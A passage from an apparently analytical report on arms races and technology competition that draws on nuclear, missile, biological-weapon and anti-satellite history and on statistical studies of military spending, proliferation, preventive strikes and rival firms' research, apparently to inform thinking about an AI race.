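Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb and data on plutonium that Soviet scientists could not measure themselves because they had no plutonium. The first Soviet bomb followed the American design. Khariton later told Holloway that he and Kurchatov chose to copy it because they were under pressure to work quickly. According to the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), Holloway believes that espionage saved months or even years. History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites an estimate of six months to two years.

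A rival with a stolen bomb design still needed uranium. In August 1945 the Soviet Union did not know where it would get enough, and that December General Leslie Groves, head of the Manhattan Project, claimed that the United States controlled about 90 per cent of the world's supply of uranium and thorium. But Soviet prospectors soon found large deposits in eastern Germany. Khariton had also found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town, which by Kurchatov's estimate saved a year in building the first reactor. This lucky find may have saved about as much time as the stolen design did.

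### Why the Baruch Plan failed

In June 1946, while it still had the only atomic bombs, the United States offered to give them up. Under a plan drafted that spring, with the physicist Robert Oppenheimer among its main authors, an international authority would own the world's uranium mines and run every nuclear plant that could serve a weapons programme. The financier Bernard Baruch, who presented the proposal to the United Nations, made it tougher. He wanted swift punishment for violators that no Security Council member could veto, and a survey of Soviet uranium resources as the first step.

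Jervis recommends splitting a large bargain into small steps, but the steps in Baruch's plan were small only for the United States. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) point out in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that the Soviet Union would have revealed its secrets first, and the United States could then have withdrawn after giving up almost nothing. Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse. All countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, so the United States would disarm first. Each country would punish its own violators, and the veto would remain.

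Stalin's cables show that he became somewhat more open to inspection. In November 1946 his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, suggested adding permanent inspection bodies to the Soviet proposal because the Americans were criticising it for having none. Stalin agreed two days later, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. But his crash programme to build a bomb continued, and Gromyko said forty years later that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. At the end of December the UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union was certain to veto it in the Security Council, and the plan had failed by early 1947. The United States was rapidly bringing its soldiers home from Europe and would not give up the bomb without firm controls, according to OSTI, an office of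 the US Department of Energy.

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. By mid-1946 both governments were negotiating largely for propaganda. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr had wanted the Americans to tell Stalin about the bomb during the war and propose joint control. Holloway began his book agreeing with Bohr, but came to think that Stalin would have built a bomb anyway. He still believes that an open statement in July 1945 might have reduced the mistrust. He notes that between Hiroshima and Baruch's speech, the two governments never discussed what the bomb meant for them.

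### The hydrogen bomb and the pledge nobody offered

When the Soviet Union caught up in 1949, some Americans wanted to get ahead again by building a hydrogen bomb, or "Super". It would use an atomic bomb to set off hydrogen fusion and could be hundreds of times as powerful as an atomic bomb alone. Lewis Strauss, a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission, called for an effort as large as the Manhattan Project. The commission consulted its scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer.

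The report of the General Advisory Committee (1949) gave the Super, the proposed hydrogen bomb, a better than even chance of success within five years, but advised against an all-out effort to build it. Six of the eight members present wanted the United States to renounce the bomb unconditionally, partly to set an example. They thought that building it would not deter the Soviet Union from building one too, and that the existing American atomic bombs were enough to answer a Soviet attack.

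In a minority statement, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi proposed inviting other nations to join a pledge not to develop the hydrogen bomb. They argued that the pledge could work "even without control machinery", because nobody could perfect such a bomb without testing it, and other countries would probably detect the test. If a country did cheat, the United States would still have its atomic bombs.

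The debate took place in secret. Secretary of State Dean Acheson asked why the Soviet Union should follow an American example of restraint, and Oppenheimer and Conant never gave him a convincing answer. On 31 January 1950 President Truman met his three advisers on the question for seven minutes. He asked whether the Russians could build a hydrogen bomb, heard that they could, and decided to go ahead.

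McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, argued in The New York Review of Books in 1982 that Truman had chosen correctly between his two options, but that his officials should have given him a third, a ban on thermonuclear tests. Bundy thought the Fermi and Rabi statement could have become such a ban with a little work. It would have needed no inspectors on Soviet soil, since the Americans had just detected the first Soviet atomic test from outside the country. Both sides could have continued their theoretical work in case the ban broke down.

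Strauss believed that if the United States waited for a Soviet hydrogen bomb before starting its own, it would never have time to catch up. Herbert York, a physicist who had directed an American weapons laboratory, compared the two countries' later tests and concluded that there would have been plenty of time. Bundy accepted York's technical argument but doubted that any president could have survived the political backlash after a Soviet success. The safety of waiting therefore depended partly on whether voters would panic, as many Americans later did over Sputnik.

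Truman's decision to develop the hydrogen bomb seems to have determined when the Soviet crash programme began. Bundy assumed that Stalin had gone ahead without hesitation, perhaps even before Truman, but he wrote before the relevant Soviet documents were published. They show that Soviet scientists reported on a hydrogen bomb in 1946 and set up two study groups in 1948, after Fuchs sent information about the American work. In the summer of 1949 the scientists recommended going ahead, but Beria was busy with the atomic bomb and did nothing. He asked for draft decrees as soon as he learned of Truman's announcement, and Stalin signed them before the end of February 1950. In his covering letter, Beria argued that the Soviet Union needed the weapon because its enemy was going to have it. Stalin might still have gone ahead without Truman's decision, since his scientists were ready and had just finished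 their previous task.

The United States exploded the first true hydrogen device, Mike, on 1 November 1952, with a yield of ten megatons (ten million tons of TNT). The Soviet Union tested a weapon with some thermonuclear fuel in August 1953, but it was a different design that yielded about 0.4 megatons and could not be made much larger. It tested a design equivalent to the American one in November 1955, at 1.6 megatons. The Soviet Union therefore took nine months to match Mike if its first test counts, and three years if only the second does. Strauss's argument for moving quickly relied on the shorter figure.

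Oppenheimer and Bush had urged Acheson to postpone the Mike test, partly because its fallout might help the Soviet Union. Research in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) suggests that they were right to worry, because British scientists worked out the key to the hydrogen bomb by analysing debris from the 1955 Soviet test. But in his Nuclear Museum interview, Holloway says that Soviet officials were not sure that Mike had been thermonuclear. They recognised the American tests of 1954 as thermonuclear, and their scientists found the right design soon afterwards. Just before testing it, Kurchatov and others wrote that they did not know whether the Americans had used the same idea, but thought it likely from the size of the explosions. If Holloway is right, the tests showed Soviet scientists that a hydrogen bomb was possible, but not how to build one.

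Soviet confusion over Mike also points to a problem with Bundy's test ban. In 1952 the Americans could monitor Soviet tests much better than the Soviets could monitor American ones, and Stalin was unlikely to trust the Americans.

### A missile race against a mistaken forecast

The Soviet Union and the United States both decided to build a long-range missile before either had tested one. In May 1954 the Soviet government approved the rocket that later launched Sputnik. The US Air Force gave its Atlas missile top priority the same year, and President Eisenhower made it a national priority in September 1955. The first Atlas missiles were ready in the autumn of 1959, at about the same time as the first Soviet ones. The Soviet lead of August 1957 was therefore in testing, and the Americans closed it with a missile they had started three years earlier.

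Sputnik had more effect on later projects than on Atlas. The Navy brought its Polaris submarine missile forward by more than two years, to 1960. Early in 1958 the Air Force won approval for Minuteman, a cheap solid-fuelled missile that could be kept ready in a silo. By then the Americans were preparing for a large Soviet force that they had forecast but that did not exist.

John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on a supposed missile gap in the Soviet Union's favour. In February 1961 his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that there was no gap, or that any gap was in America's favour. Kennedy still expanded Polaris and Minuteman production in the following weeks, and he kept building after satellite photographs showed that September that the Soviet Union had only a handful of launchers. The United States eventually had 1,054 intercontinental missiles on land and 656 missiles in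 submarines. The supposed gap could explain why the build-up started but not why it became so large. McNamara's figure of 1,000 Minutemen was partly a compromise with an Air Force that wanted far more.

In October 1961 McNamara's deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, announced that even after a surprise attack, the United States could strike back with at least as much force as the Soviet Union could use in a first strike. Khrushchev, who already knew how few missiles he had, learned from this that the Americans knew it too and that he could no longer bluff.

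### Cuba, the test ban and the Soviet build-up

In 1962 Khrushchev secretly sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba, from which they could reach the United States. His motives were mixed, but the missiles would have quickly and partly made up for the Soviet shortage of intercontinental missiles. When the United States discovered them in October, it had about 180 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had a few dozen. After thirteen days of crisis, Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles in Cuba in return for an American promise not to invade the island and a secret assurance that American missiles would leave Turkey.

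The crisis led to both restraint and matching. In August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They had been discussing tests since 1958 and had observed an informal pause until the Soviet Union openly ended it in 1961. Underground tests remained legal because the two sides could not agree on how to check for them. The Americans wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory to tell small explosions from earthquakes, but Khrushchev would accept no more than three. Both sides could detect tests above ground from a distance, so the treaty needed no inspectors, much as Fermi and Rabi had foreseen.

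The Soviet Union set out to match the Americans in numbers of nuclear weapons. During most of the 1950s its stockpile had been about a tenth the size of theirs. Holloway places the decision to catch up after the Cuban missile crisis and thinks its purpose was political, because Soviet leaders believed the Americans would treat them as equals only if they had as many weapons. But the crisis cannot explain all of the build-up, because Moscow approved one of its two main missiles in April 1962, six months before the crisis, and the other in March 1963. The number of Soviet intercontinental missiles passed the American total in about 1970.

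President Johnson proposed talks with the Soviet Union on missiles and missile defences in 1967. The talks were about to begin in 1968 when the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia, which delayed them until November 1969. In May 1972 the two countries agreed to severe limits on missile defences and a five-year freeze on offensive launchers. The freeze allowed the Soviet Union 1,618 land-based missiles and the United States 1,054, but the United States had more bombers and warheads. Each side would check the other's compliance by satellite and other remote means, and promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring. *The Baruch Plan*, a study published that year by the House Foreign Affairs Committee, expressed hope that the failure of 1946 would hold lessons for the next round.

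The freeze counted launchers but did not cover multiple warheads, which let one missile attack several targets. The United States had developed them partly to overwhelm Soviet missile defences. It tested them in 1968 and deployed them from 1970. That year the Americans offered to ban them if the Soviet Union accepted inspectors, and the Soviet Union offered to ban their production but not their testing. Both sides were content to drop the subject. The American offer would have required inspections, which Moscow always refused. The Soviet offer would have let Moscow finish the tests it still needed while the Americans gave up a weapon they already had.

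The United States had kept multiple warheads, in which it led, out of the agreement, and its lead lasted about five years. The Soviet Union began deploying its own in 1975. Soviet missiles were larger and could carry more warheads, so by the end of the decade American officials feared that a Soviet first strike could destroy most of their land-based missiles.

### Seventeen days in May 1998

India tested nuclear weapons on 11 and 13 May 1998. Pakistan announced five nuclear explosions on 28 May and a sixth on 30 May. It could respond within seventeen days because it had started its weapons programme in January 1972, soon after India helped East Pakistan become independent as Bangladesh and more than two years before India's first nuclear explosion in May 1974.

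India's 1974 test made Pakistan's bomb project more urgent. The metallurgist A. Q. Khan then brought stolen uranium centrifuge designs home from the Netherlands, and by the mid-1980s Pakistan could probably have assembled a bomb. It had also dug test tunnels in the mountains of Baluchistan. It held off testing because it feared American sanctions and because uncertainty about its weapons already gave India a reason to be careful.

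India's tests made it harder for Pakistan to keep waiting. Indian ministers warned Pakistan that the balance of power had shifted, and much of the Pakistani public demanded an answer. President Clinton telephoned the prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, several times and offered aid and aircraft if he held back, but Sharif went ahead with the tests. The seventeen days between India's first tests and Pakistan's show how long his government took to decide and to prepare the tunnels, not how quickly a follower can acquire such a weapon.

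India had its own reasons for testing, including China's bomb, which dated from 1964. In 1995 American satellites detected preparations at the Indian test site, and American pressure helped stop them. In 1998 Indian engineers worked at night and hid their equipment by day, so the Americans had no warning of the tests and could not object beforehand.

Both countries then announced they would stop nuclear testing, and neither has tested a nuclear weapon since. They have agreed to warn each other of missile tests but not to limit the size of their arsenals, and both arsenals have grown.

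### Biological weapons: a renunciation that the rival didn't believe

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and destroy its stocks. The country had run a large programme since 1943, and it did not wait to see what the Soviet Union would do. Nixon's advisers thought biological weapons were too slow and unpredictable to be of much military use to a country with nuclear weapons. The weapons were also cheap, and poorer countries might copy them if the United States kept showing that they worked. As the leader in this field, the United States therefore had an interest in giving them up altogether.

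The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972, banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but had no inspection system. The Soviet Union signed it, and within about two years had set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes, to expand its secret programme. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked on the programme.

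The Soviet biological weapons programme dated from the 1920s, so no American action started it. Several things may explain why it grew. Some Soviet officials later said that they had never believed Nixon had ended the American programme and had assumed that it continued in secret. The former diplomat Raymond Garthoff has suggested that American intelligence reinforced this belief by feeding Moscow false reports of secret American work. Soviet biologists also told their leaders that new techniques could produce better weapons and that the country was falling behind the West in genetics, which was true, but only of civilian science.

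In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. Western governments did not learn the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist, defected to Britain. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had broken the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States had honoured the convention without being able to verify Soviet compliance.

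### Shooting down satellites

China destroyed one of its own weather satellites with a missile on 11 January 2007, leaving more than 3,000 pieces of debris large enough to track. In February 2008 the United States shot down a failing spy satellite. It said the satellite's toxic fuel was dangerous, but many people saw the shootdown as a response to China. The United States had first destroyed a satellite in 1985, and the weapon it used in 2008 was a modified missile-defence interceptor, so, like Pakistan in 1998, it was demonstrating an ability it already had.

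India is a better example of a country responding to China. It had worked on missile defence since the late 1990s, but its officials began to talk openly about anti-satellite technology only after the Chinese test. In January 2010 the head of its defence research agency said that work on the components was under way, and India destroyed a satellite in March 2019. Russia did the same in November 2021, and the debris forced astronauts on the International Space Station, two of them Russian, to take shelter.

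In April 2022 the United States promised not to carry out destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles and asked other countries to do the same. By the end of 2023 thirty-six countries had joined it, including Japan, Britain and every member of the European Union. None of them had destroyed a satellite with a missile. China, Russia and India, which had done so, did not join. China and Russia want a treaty against weapons in space instead, and complain that the American pledge lets the United States keep all its interceptors. Germany had objected to Churchill's proposed naval holiday for much the same reason.

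### Did the lead cause the response?

Some of the seven cases contain more than one competition, so the table has eight rows.

| Capability (leader, follower) | Visible to the follower | Follower's programme began | Matched | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb (US, USSR) | October 1941 through spies; August 1945 through use | September 1942 | August 1949 | Baruch Plan failed in 1946; partial test ban, 1963 |
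| Hydrogen bomb (US, USSR) | January 1950 | 1948; crash programme from February 1950 | August 1953 or November 1955 | Partial test ban, 1963 |
| Intercontinental missile (USSR, US) | August 1957 | 1954 | Late 1959 | 1972 |
| Number of missiles (US, USSR) | By October 1961 | 1962–63 | About 1970 | 1972 |
| Multiple warheads (US, USSR) | 1968 | About 1969 | 1975 | 1979 treaty, never ratified |
| Nuclear explosion (India, Pakistan) | May 1974 | January 1972 | Mid-1980s in secret; May 1998 by test | Each stopped testing in 1998 |
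| Biological weapons (US, USSR) | 1946 | 1920s | Unclear | 1972 |
| Anti-satellite missile (China, India) | January 2007 | By 2010 | March 2019 | American pledge of 2022, which neither has joined |

In five of the eight rows, the follower had begun work before the leader announced, tested or used its weapon. The exceptions are the Soviet missile build-up, Soviet multiple warheads and the Indian anti-satellite missile, and in each of these the follower was extending something it already had. A visible lead more often changed the size and timing of a programme than started one, most dramatically after Hiroshima and in February 1950.

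### Do limits follow parity?

The table seems to support the idea that rivals agree on limits only after the follower has caught up. No treaty in it restricted a weapon that only one rival had. The Baruch Plan would have done so, but it failed. The 1972 agreement came within two or three years of parity in launchers and did not limit warheads, in which one side led.

The 1963 test ban fits the link between parity and arms limits less well. The Soviet Union had matched the American hydrogen bomb but was far behind in numbers. It could sign because the treaty limited where both sides could test, not how many weapons they could have, and so did not make the American lead permanent. Parity seems to matter most for limits on numbers, but Japan signed the Washington Treaty even though it allowed Japan only three-fifths as much tonnage as Britain or the United States.

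Nixon gave up biological weapons without asking whether the Soviet programme was larger or smaller than the American one. States have also banned weapons that nobody had yet fielded. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, for example, forbids placing nuclear weapons in orbit. But states that catch up with a rival do not always accept limits. India, Russia and China can all destroy satellites, and none of them has given up testing anti-satellite weapons.

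Treaties take years to negotiate, and in most of these cases the follower caught up within about a decade. Most limits would therefore have come after matching even if the two were unrelated.

### Does restraint need verification?

These cases show that restraint can work without inspectors on the ground. The agreements of 1963 and 1972 had no such inspectors, but they limited things that the other side could observe from a distance, such as explosions in the atmosphere, missile silos and large radars. The negotiators left out small underground tests and the number of warheads inside a missile because outsiders could not check them. Destroying a satellite or setting off a sizable nuclear explosion in South Asia is also hard to hide.

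The Biological Weapons Convention covered work that could be done in any closed laboratory, and the Soviet Union violated it for nearly two decades. The Soviet Union also violated the 1972 treaty on missile defences by building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk. American satellites found the radar in 1983, before it was finished, and the Soviet Union later admitted the breach and dismantled the radar. The contrast suggests that verification matters more for catching violations in time than for getting states to sign.

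Remote observation also avoided much of the problem that Coe and Vaynman identified, that inspectors may learn enough to help plan an attack. But its effect on the 1972 agreements is hard to separate from that of parity. Reconnaissance satellites began returning photographs in 1960, and the Soviet Union reached parity ten years later. Either development could have made the agreements possible, or both may have been necessary.

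Unilateral restraint can last without verification when a government has little use for the weapon. That is why the United States kept its 1969 promise to give up biological weapons. It would be unwise to expect the same restraint with a weapon its generals valued.

### What seven famous cases cannot show

The Soviet Union and the United States were the rivals in six of the table's eight rows. These six are episodes in one long relationship, and each side remembered the earlier ones. The negotiators of 1972 had learned from 1963, and the Soviet officials who distrusted Nixon in 1969 had spent two decades competing with the United States. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the whole struggle over controlling the bomb may amount to a single observation, because one large shock could have changed the outcome. They therefore put more weight on how officials reasoned than on the outcome.

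Whether limits follow parity also depends on how matching is defined. The 1963 test ban came after matching if that means having the same kind of weapon, but about seven years before it if that means having a similar number. Someone could therefore support either conclusion by choosing the definition that fits it.

Finally, these cases are famous because the rivals raced, came close to war or signed a treaty. A government that saw a rival's new weapon and did nothing left historians much less to study. Even after Hiroshima, most states never tried to build a bomb, and none of them appears in the table.

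## Statistical studies of whether rivals respond

Statistical studies can include cases that historians often overlook, such as military budgets that hardly changed and states that built no nuclear weapons after a neighbour did. These studies cover military spending, nuclear programmes and company research, and rivals respond much more clearly in some of these data than in others.

### Military spending

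Richardson tested his equations on the military spending of the two European alliances from 1908 to 1914. Spending grew exponentially, as it would in a runaway race. He took this as support, though he noted that other wars had broken out without an arms race. *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* (Smith, 2020) explains that the test is weaker than it looks, because spending would follow the same curve if each country's arms industry pushed up its budget regardless of the other side, or if both countries were arming against someone else. British and German naval budgets, for example, could have risen together even if only Britain was reacting.

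If one country raises its military budget by 5 per cent every year and another by 4 per cent, the correlation between the two budgets over thirty years will be above 0.99, even if neither country responds to the other. Economists therefore ask whether a rival's spending helps to predict a country's budget after accounting for that country's own past spending.

Last year's military budget is usually a very good guide to this year's, because soldiers still need paying and half-built ships still need finishing. That leaves little for other factors to explain. If a country each year spends 90 per cent of its previous budget, plus 5 per cent of its rival's budget and a fixed sum, a permanent rise of 100 in the rival's spending adds 5 to the country's own in the first year and 50 in the long run. If the 90 per cent were 95, the long-run increase would be the full 100. A few decades of annual figures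 can't easily separate 90 from 95, yet the difference determines whether the country eventually matches half of its rival's increase or all of it. Smith adds that nobody quite knows what the share carried over from the previous budget measures. It could reflect economic exhaustion, slow adjustment towards a target, or the inertia of a defence ministry.

The evidence is mixed even for the United States and the Soviet Union, where a reaction should be easiest to find. Thomas Cusack and Michael Ward (1981) found that equations based on domestic politics and economics did better than arms-race equations for the two superpowers and China. Charles Ostrom and Robin Marra (1986) found that American defence budgets responded to American estimates of Soviet spending, along with domestic pressures such as public opinion. Using the estimates made sense because officials in Washington were reading them.

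Estimates of Soviet military spending could change without any change in Soviet weapons. In 1976 the CIA roughly doubled its estimate of the share of national income that the Soviet Union spent on defence, from 6–8 per cent to 11–13 per cent, mainly because it had decided that Soviet arms factories were less efficient than it had believed. An American who looked only at the new percentage might have thought that the Soviet Union was suddenly expanding its forces, when it was paying more than the CIA had thought for the same forces. Military spending is an input, and Smith warns that it may be a poor measure of the capability it produces.

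India and Pakistan provide better evidence of a reaction. Smith reports that from 1962 to 1997 their military spending, adjusted for inflation, fitted a fairly stable equation in which each country responded to the other. The relationship then seems to have broken down at about the time both countries tested nuclear weapons. If the tests caused the break, the equation failed just when it might have been used to predict the response to a new weapon. It may also have fitted the earlier years partly by chance, since 36 years of data on two countries is not much.

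*Evidence of asymmetric cointegration between the military expenditures of India and Pakistan* (2008) tests whether the two countries' spending is cointegrated, meaning that the two series wander but keep returning to a stable long-run relationship. The adjustment is asymmetric if they return faster from one side than from the other. This is a stricter test than checking whether both countries' spending rises. But the same study reports that researchers using many methods and data sets had found little sign of a clear-cut arms race across rival pairs in general. Most surveys of the field that Smith cites agree.

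Another approach is to pool data from many countries. *Determining Military Expenditures* (Dunne, Perlo-Freeman and Smith, 2009) used spending figures for 1988 to 2003 and included other countries' spending among the possible causes of a country's own. Pooling gives more observations, but it mixes differences between countries with changes within each country. Israel spends a larger share of its income on defence than Costa Rica does, and so do several of Israel's neighbours. This comparison shows that dangerous regions are heavily armed, but testing whether Israel responds to its neighbours requires checking whether it spent more when they did. Dunne and colleagues found that the two kinds of estimate differed, and that results also depended on how they accounted for the effect of past spending on current spending.

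A researcher may find no reaction because they chose the wrong measure or assumed the wrong delay, but trying enough measures, delays and periods will probably turn up a reaction somewhere. The spending studies are therefore better evidence that rivals don't follow a fixed rule of matching than that they don't match at all. Governments may respond strongly to some weapons and ignore others, and an annual budget total would hide the difference.

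### Nuclear dominoes

Nine states have nuclear weapons today. South Africa built a few bombs and dismantled them, and three former Soviet republics gave up the weapons they had inherited. That is fewer nuclear states than many people expected in the early 1960s, when they thought each new bomb would push the owner's rivals into building their own. In March 1963 President Kennedy said he could imagine 15, 20 or even 25 nuclear powers in the 1970s.

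Singh and Way (2004), in *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation*, treated exploring, pursuing and acquiring nuclear weapons as three separate stages. They applied hazard models, which estimate the chance that a state which has not yet taken a step will take it in a given year, to data on 154 countries from 1945 to 2000. States with a long-standing rival or frequent military disputes were more likely to move towards a bomb. Richer and more industrial states were also more likely to do so, up to a point, while states with a great-power protector or strong trading ties were less likely.

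A rival can greatly raise the risk of proliferation without producing many bombs. Suppose a state without a rival has a 0.2 per cent chance of starting a programme each year, and a rival triples it to 0.6 per cent. Over twenty years the chance rises from 4 to 11 per cent, so most states with rivals would still do nothing. (These figures are only an illustration, not Singh and Way's estimates.)

Singh and Way measured whether a state had a rival, but not whether that rival had a bomb. Their results support the broad idea that insecure states want nuclear weapons, rather than the narrower one that states build them because a rival has. Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke (2007) studied the years from 1939 to 1992 and separated running a weapons programme from owning a weapon. Security fears helped to explain both. Technical capability mattered most for having a programme, while economic resources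 and domestic politics mattered for finishing one. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states have promised not to build nuclear weapons, were less likely to start a programme. This may be partly because states that wanted a bomb didn't join.

Nicholas Miller, in *Nuclear Dominoes* (2014), argues that the 1960s forecasts of nuclear spread failed partly because American officials believed them. After China's first test in 1964, several governments in Asia and the Pacific became more interested in a weapon of their own. In response, the United States worked harder to stop the spread, which kept some countries from going nuclear. On this account, the small number of nuclear states understates how many countries began a response, because it includes only those that completed one.

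Gartzke and Kroenig, introducing a set of statistical studies in 2014, report that security guarantees from an ally reduce a state's incentive to build its own nuclear weapons. South Korea shows both the effect and its limits. It began a secret weapons programme in the early 1970s, when the United States was withdrawing troops, and dropped it a few years later under American pressure. But the United States did not give guarantees at random. If it gave the firmest ones to the allies most tempted to build a bomb, a simple comparison would understate their effect.

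Sanctions pose a similar problem. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), Miller points out that the governments that fear sanctions most may never start a programme, which may help explain why sanctions seem to fail against most of the states that face them. Since the late 1970s, the United States has threatened by law to cut off aid to states that seek the bomb, and those that went ahead anyway mostly had little American trade or aid to lose. By contrast, one of the studies that Gartzke and Kroenig introduce found that technical assistance from the International Atomic Energy Agency, though meant for peaceful uses, increased the likelihood of proliferation.

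All these studies rest on a handful of nuclear states. PNNL, an American government laboratory, built a forecasting model with Singh and Way's stages and tested it on past years as well as the present one, because too few states were at some stage of proliferation at any one time. This adds observations, but those from the same country in consecutive years, such as Pakistan in 1975 and 1976, are hardly independent. Alexander Montgomery and Scott Sagan (2009) showed that researchers disagreed about when programmes had begun, and changing a few dates can affect the results when there are so few cases. Mark Bell later retested the proposed causes with several methods and found that few were robust and that they added little to forecasts.

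### Attacks on nuclear programmes

A state can also try to stop a rival from getting the bomb. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected the known cases from 1941 to 2000 in which one state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, nuclear sites in a state without nuclear weapons. States have carried out such attacks on more than a dozen occasions since 1941, according to Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*. His account includes these cases, some of them from after 2000 or against states that already had the bomb:

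| Date | Attacker or planner | Target | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1942–44 | Britain and its allies | German heavy-water supply in Norway | Repeated attacks |
| Early 1960s | United States | China | No attack; China tested in 1964 |
| 1967 | Egypt | Israel | No attack |
| 1969 | Soviet Union | China, already nuclear | No attack |
| 1970s | Soviet Union | South Africa | United States declined to help; no attack |
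| 1980 | Iran | Iraq's Osiraq reactor | Minor damage |
| 1981 | Israel | Osiraq again | Reactor destroyed |
| 1982–87 | India | Pakistan | Plans made; no attack |
| From 1984 | Iraq | Iran's Bushehr power plant | Several raids |
| 1991 | United States | Iraq | Many sites hit, others missed |
| 1994 | United States | North Korea | Diplomatic agreement |
| 2007 | Israel | Syria | Reactor destroyed |

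Most of the attacks happened during wars already under way. In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2012), Fuhrmann and Kreps counted only two peacetime strikes since 1941, the Israeli raids on Iraq and Syria. Israel had fought both countries before.

A state was more likely to attack, or seriously consider attacking, if it had a history of violent conflict with the target, if the target's government was highly autocratic, or if their foreign-policy interests were opposed. Fuhrmann contrasts this with Algeria, which was on poor terms with Israel and may have wanted a bomb, but had never fought a major war with Israel, and Israel did not attack its reactors. Every non-nuclear state that suffered a strike was undemocratic, although several democracies had also considered or built nuclear weapons.

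The estimated effect of violent conflict is 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 4.8, so the effect is clearly positive but its size is uncertain. FORRT's *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, an entry in an online record of repeated studies, lists a 2020 rerun of the original code on the original data that produced the same figure. The rerun confirms the calculation but adds no new attacks to the data.

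Fuhrmann and Kreps found no sign that fear of retaliation or international condemnation held states back. Yet American officials decided against bombing China and North Korea partly because of the expected military consequences, and Indian officials feared condemnation if they struck Pakistan. The study's definition may explain some of this difference, because it counts governments that planned an attack and then backed out from fear as having seriously considered one. Fear of the consequences may therefore come too late to affect the count.

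In 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an attack on Iran was less likely than the newspapers suggested, because neither Israel nor the United States had fought an open war with it. Iran and Israel exchanged direct missile and air attacks in 2024, so the missing condition was present when Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Because this predictor can change within a year, it is of limited use for a forecast over a decade.

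Sobek, Foster and Robison found that a state's risk of attack rises as it gets closer to a nuclear weapon. *Unfair Fights* (data in *Replication Data for: Unfair fights*) reports that preventive conflict is more likely when the two sides start out very unequal. It finds that such conflict is not especially likely when a rising state is about to draw level, which many scholars consider the most dangerous case.

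These results fit the case of a strong state that wants to keep a weaker one weak. Fuhrmann and Kreps's data cover only targets without nuclear weapons, so they are a poor guide to whether a follower would attack a leader, which is what Hendrycks and colleagues expect in a race for superintelligence. Fuhrmann mentions that Libya wanted to strike Israel's reactor after the raid on Osiraq but could find no partner, and that Iraq fired missiles at the reactor during the 1991 war and missed. The small number of attacks doesn't show that threats are empty. In Debs and Monteiro's model, a state that expects an attack doesn't start a programme, so the most effective threats never lead to an attack.

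### Rival firms

Companies provide finer data than states, because there are more of them and many record what they spend on each project. For *Racing to Invest?* (1994), Iain Cockburn and Rebecca Henderson obtained internal figures from ten large drug companies, broken down by research programme. If the companies had been racing as patent-race models describe, each one's spending on a disease should have followed its rivals' spending on it, but the correlation was weak. Spending depended more on each company's existing skills, the cost of changing direction, and new scientific opportunities.

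Companies also tended to have more success when their rivals did. Drug research is not winner-take-all, since several medicines for high blood pressure can all make money, and one firm's published findings may help another's chemists. But the ten companies were large and established, so the study provides little evidence about small firms that a rival's progress might have driven out.

Josh Lerner (1997) found a stronger response among makers of computer disk drives. He followed the industry from 1971 to 1988 and ranked firms by how densely their drives stored data. Firms behind the leader were more likely to innovate than the leader. Patent-race models in which a small lead discourages the follower predict the opposite. The gap was unusually visible, because a competitor could buy the leading drive and take it apart.

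Some of this may reflect easier progress rather than greater effort. A firm whose drives hold 60 per cent as much as the leader's can improve by a third and still be behind, perhaps by adopting parts that the leader has already shown to work, while the leader has to do something new to improve. Lerner's result is therefore good evidence that followers in this industry kept improving, but weaker evidence that seeing the leader made them try harder.

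The two industries differ in how a follower could respond to a lead. Disk-drive makers frequently released better models, while a drug company may need years to assemble a research team and many more to get a medicine approved. A drug company could therefore react promptly to a rival's discovery but hardly change its spending that year.

Firms in one industry may also raise their research budgets together because science has opened a new opportunity for all of them. Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen (2013) dealt with this by using differences in American research tax credits, which make research cheaper for the firms that receive them without making the science more promising. They found that firms tended to do more research when their competitors did, and that a competitor's research reduced a firm's market value. This is evidence of a response to rivals' spending, not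 to their achievements.

Neil Thompson and Jeffrey Kuhn (2020) came closer to measuring the effect of a visible success. They identified patent races in which applicants tried to patent nearly the same invention at nearly the same time, and found that winners did significantly more follow-on research than losers. Losers may have been discouraged, but a patent also gives the winner a legal right to stop them from using the invention, so the result would not apply directly to a technology that anyone may copy.

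*Trials and Terminations* (Joshua Krieger, 2021) examined how drug companies responded when a competitor abandoned a project. They became more than twice as likely to drop their own project if it used the same technology for the same disease, even though they had one fewer product to compete with. They had learned from the competitor's failure that the approach probably didn't work. This suggests that what a rival's result reveals about the problem can outweigh its effect on competition. A rival's success, which shows that an approach can work, may not have an equally strong effect, because starting a project takes much longer than cancelling one.

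### What the follower knew

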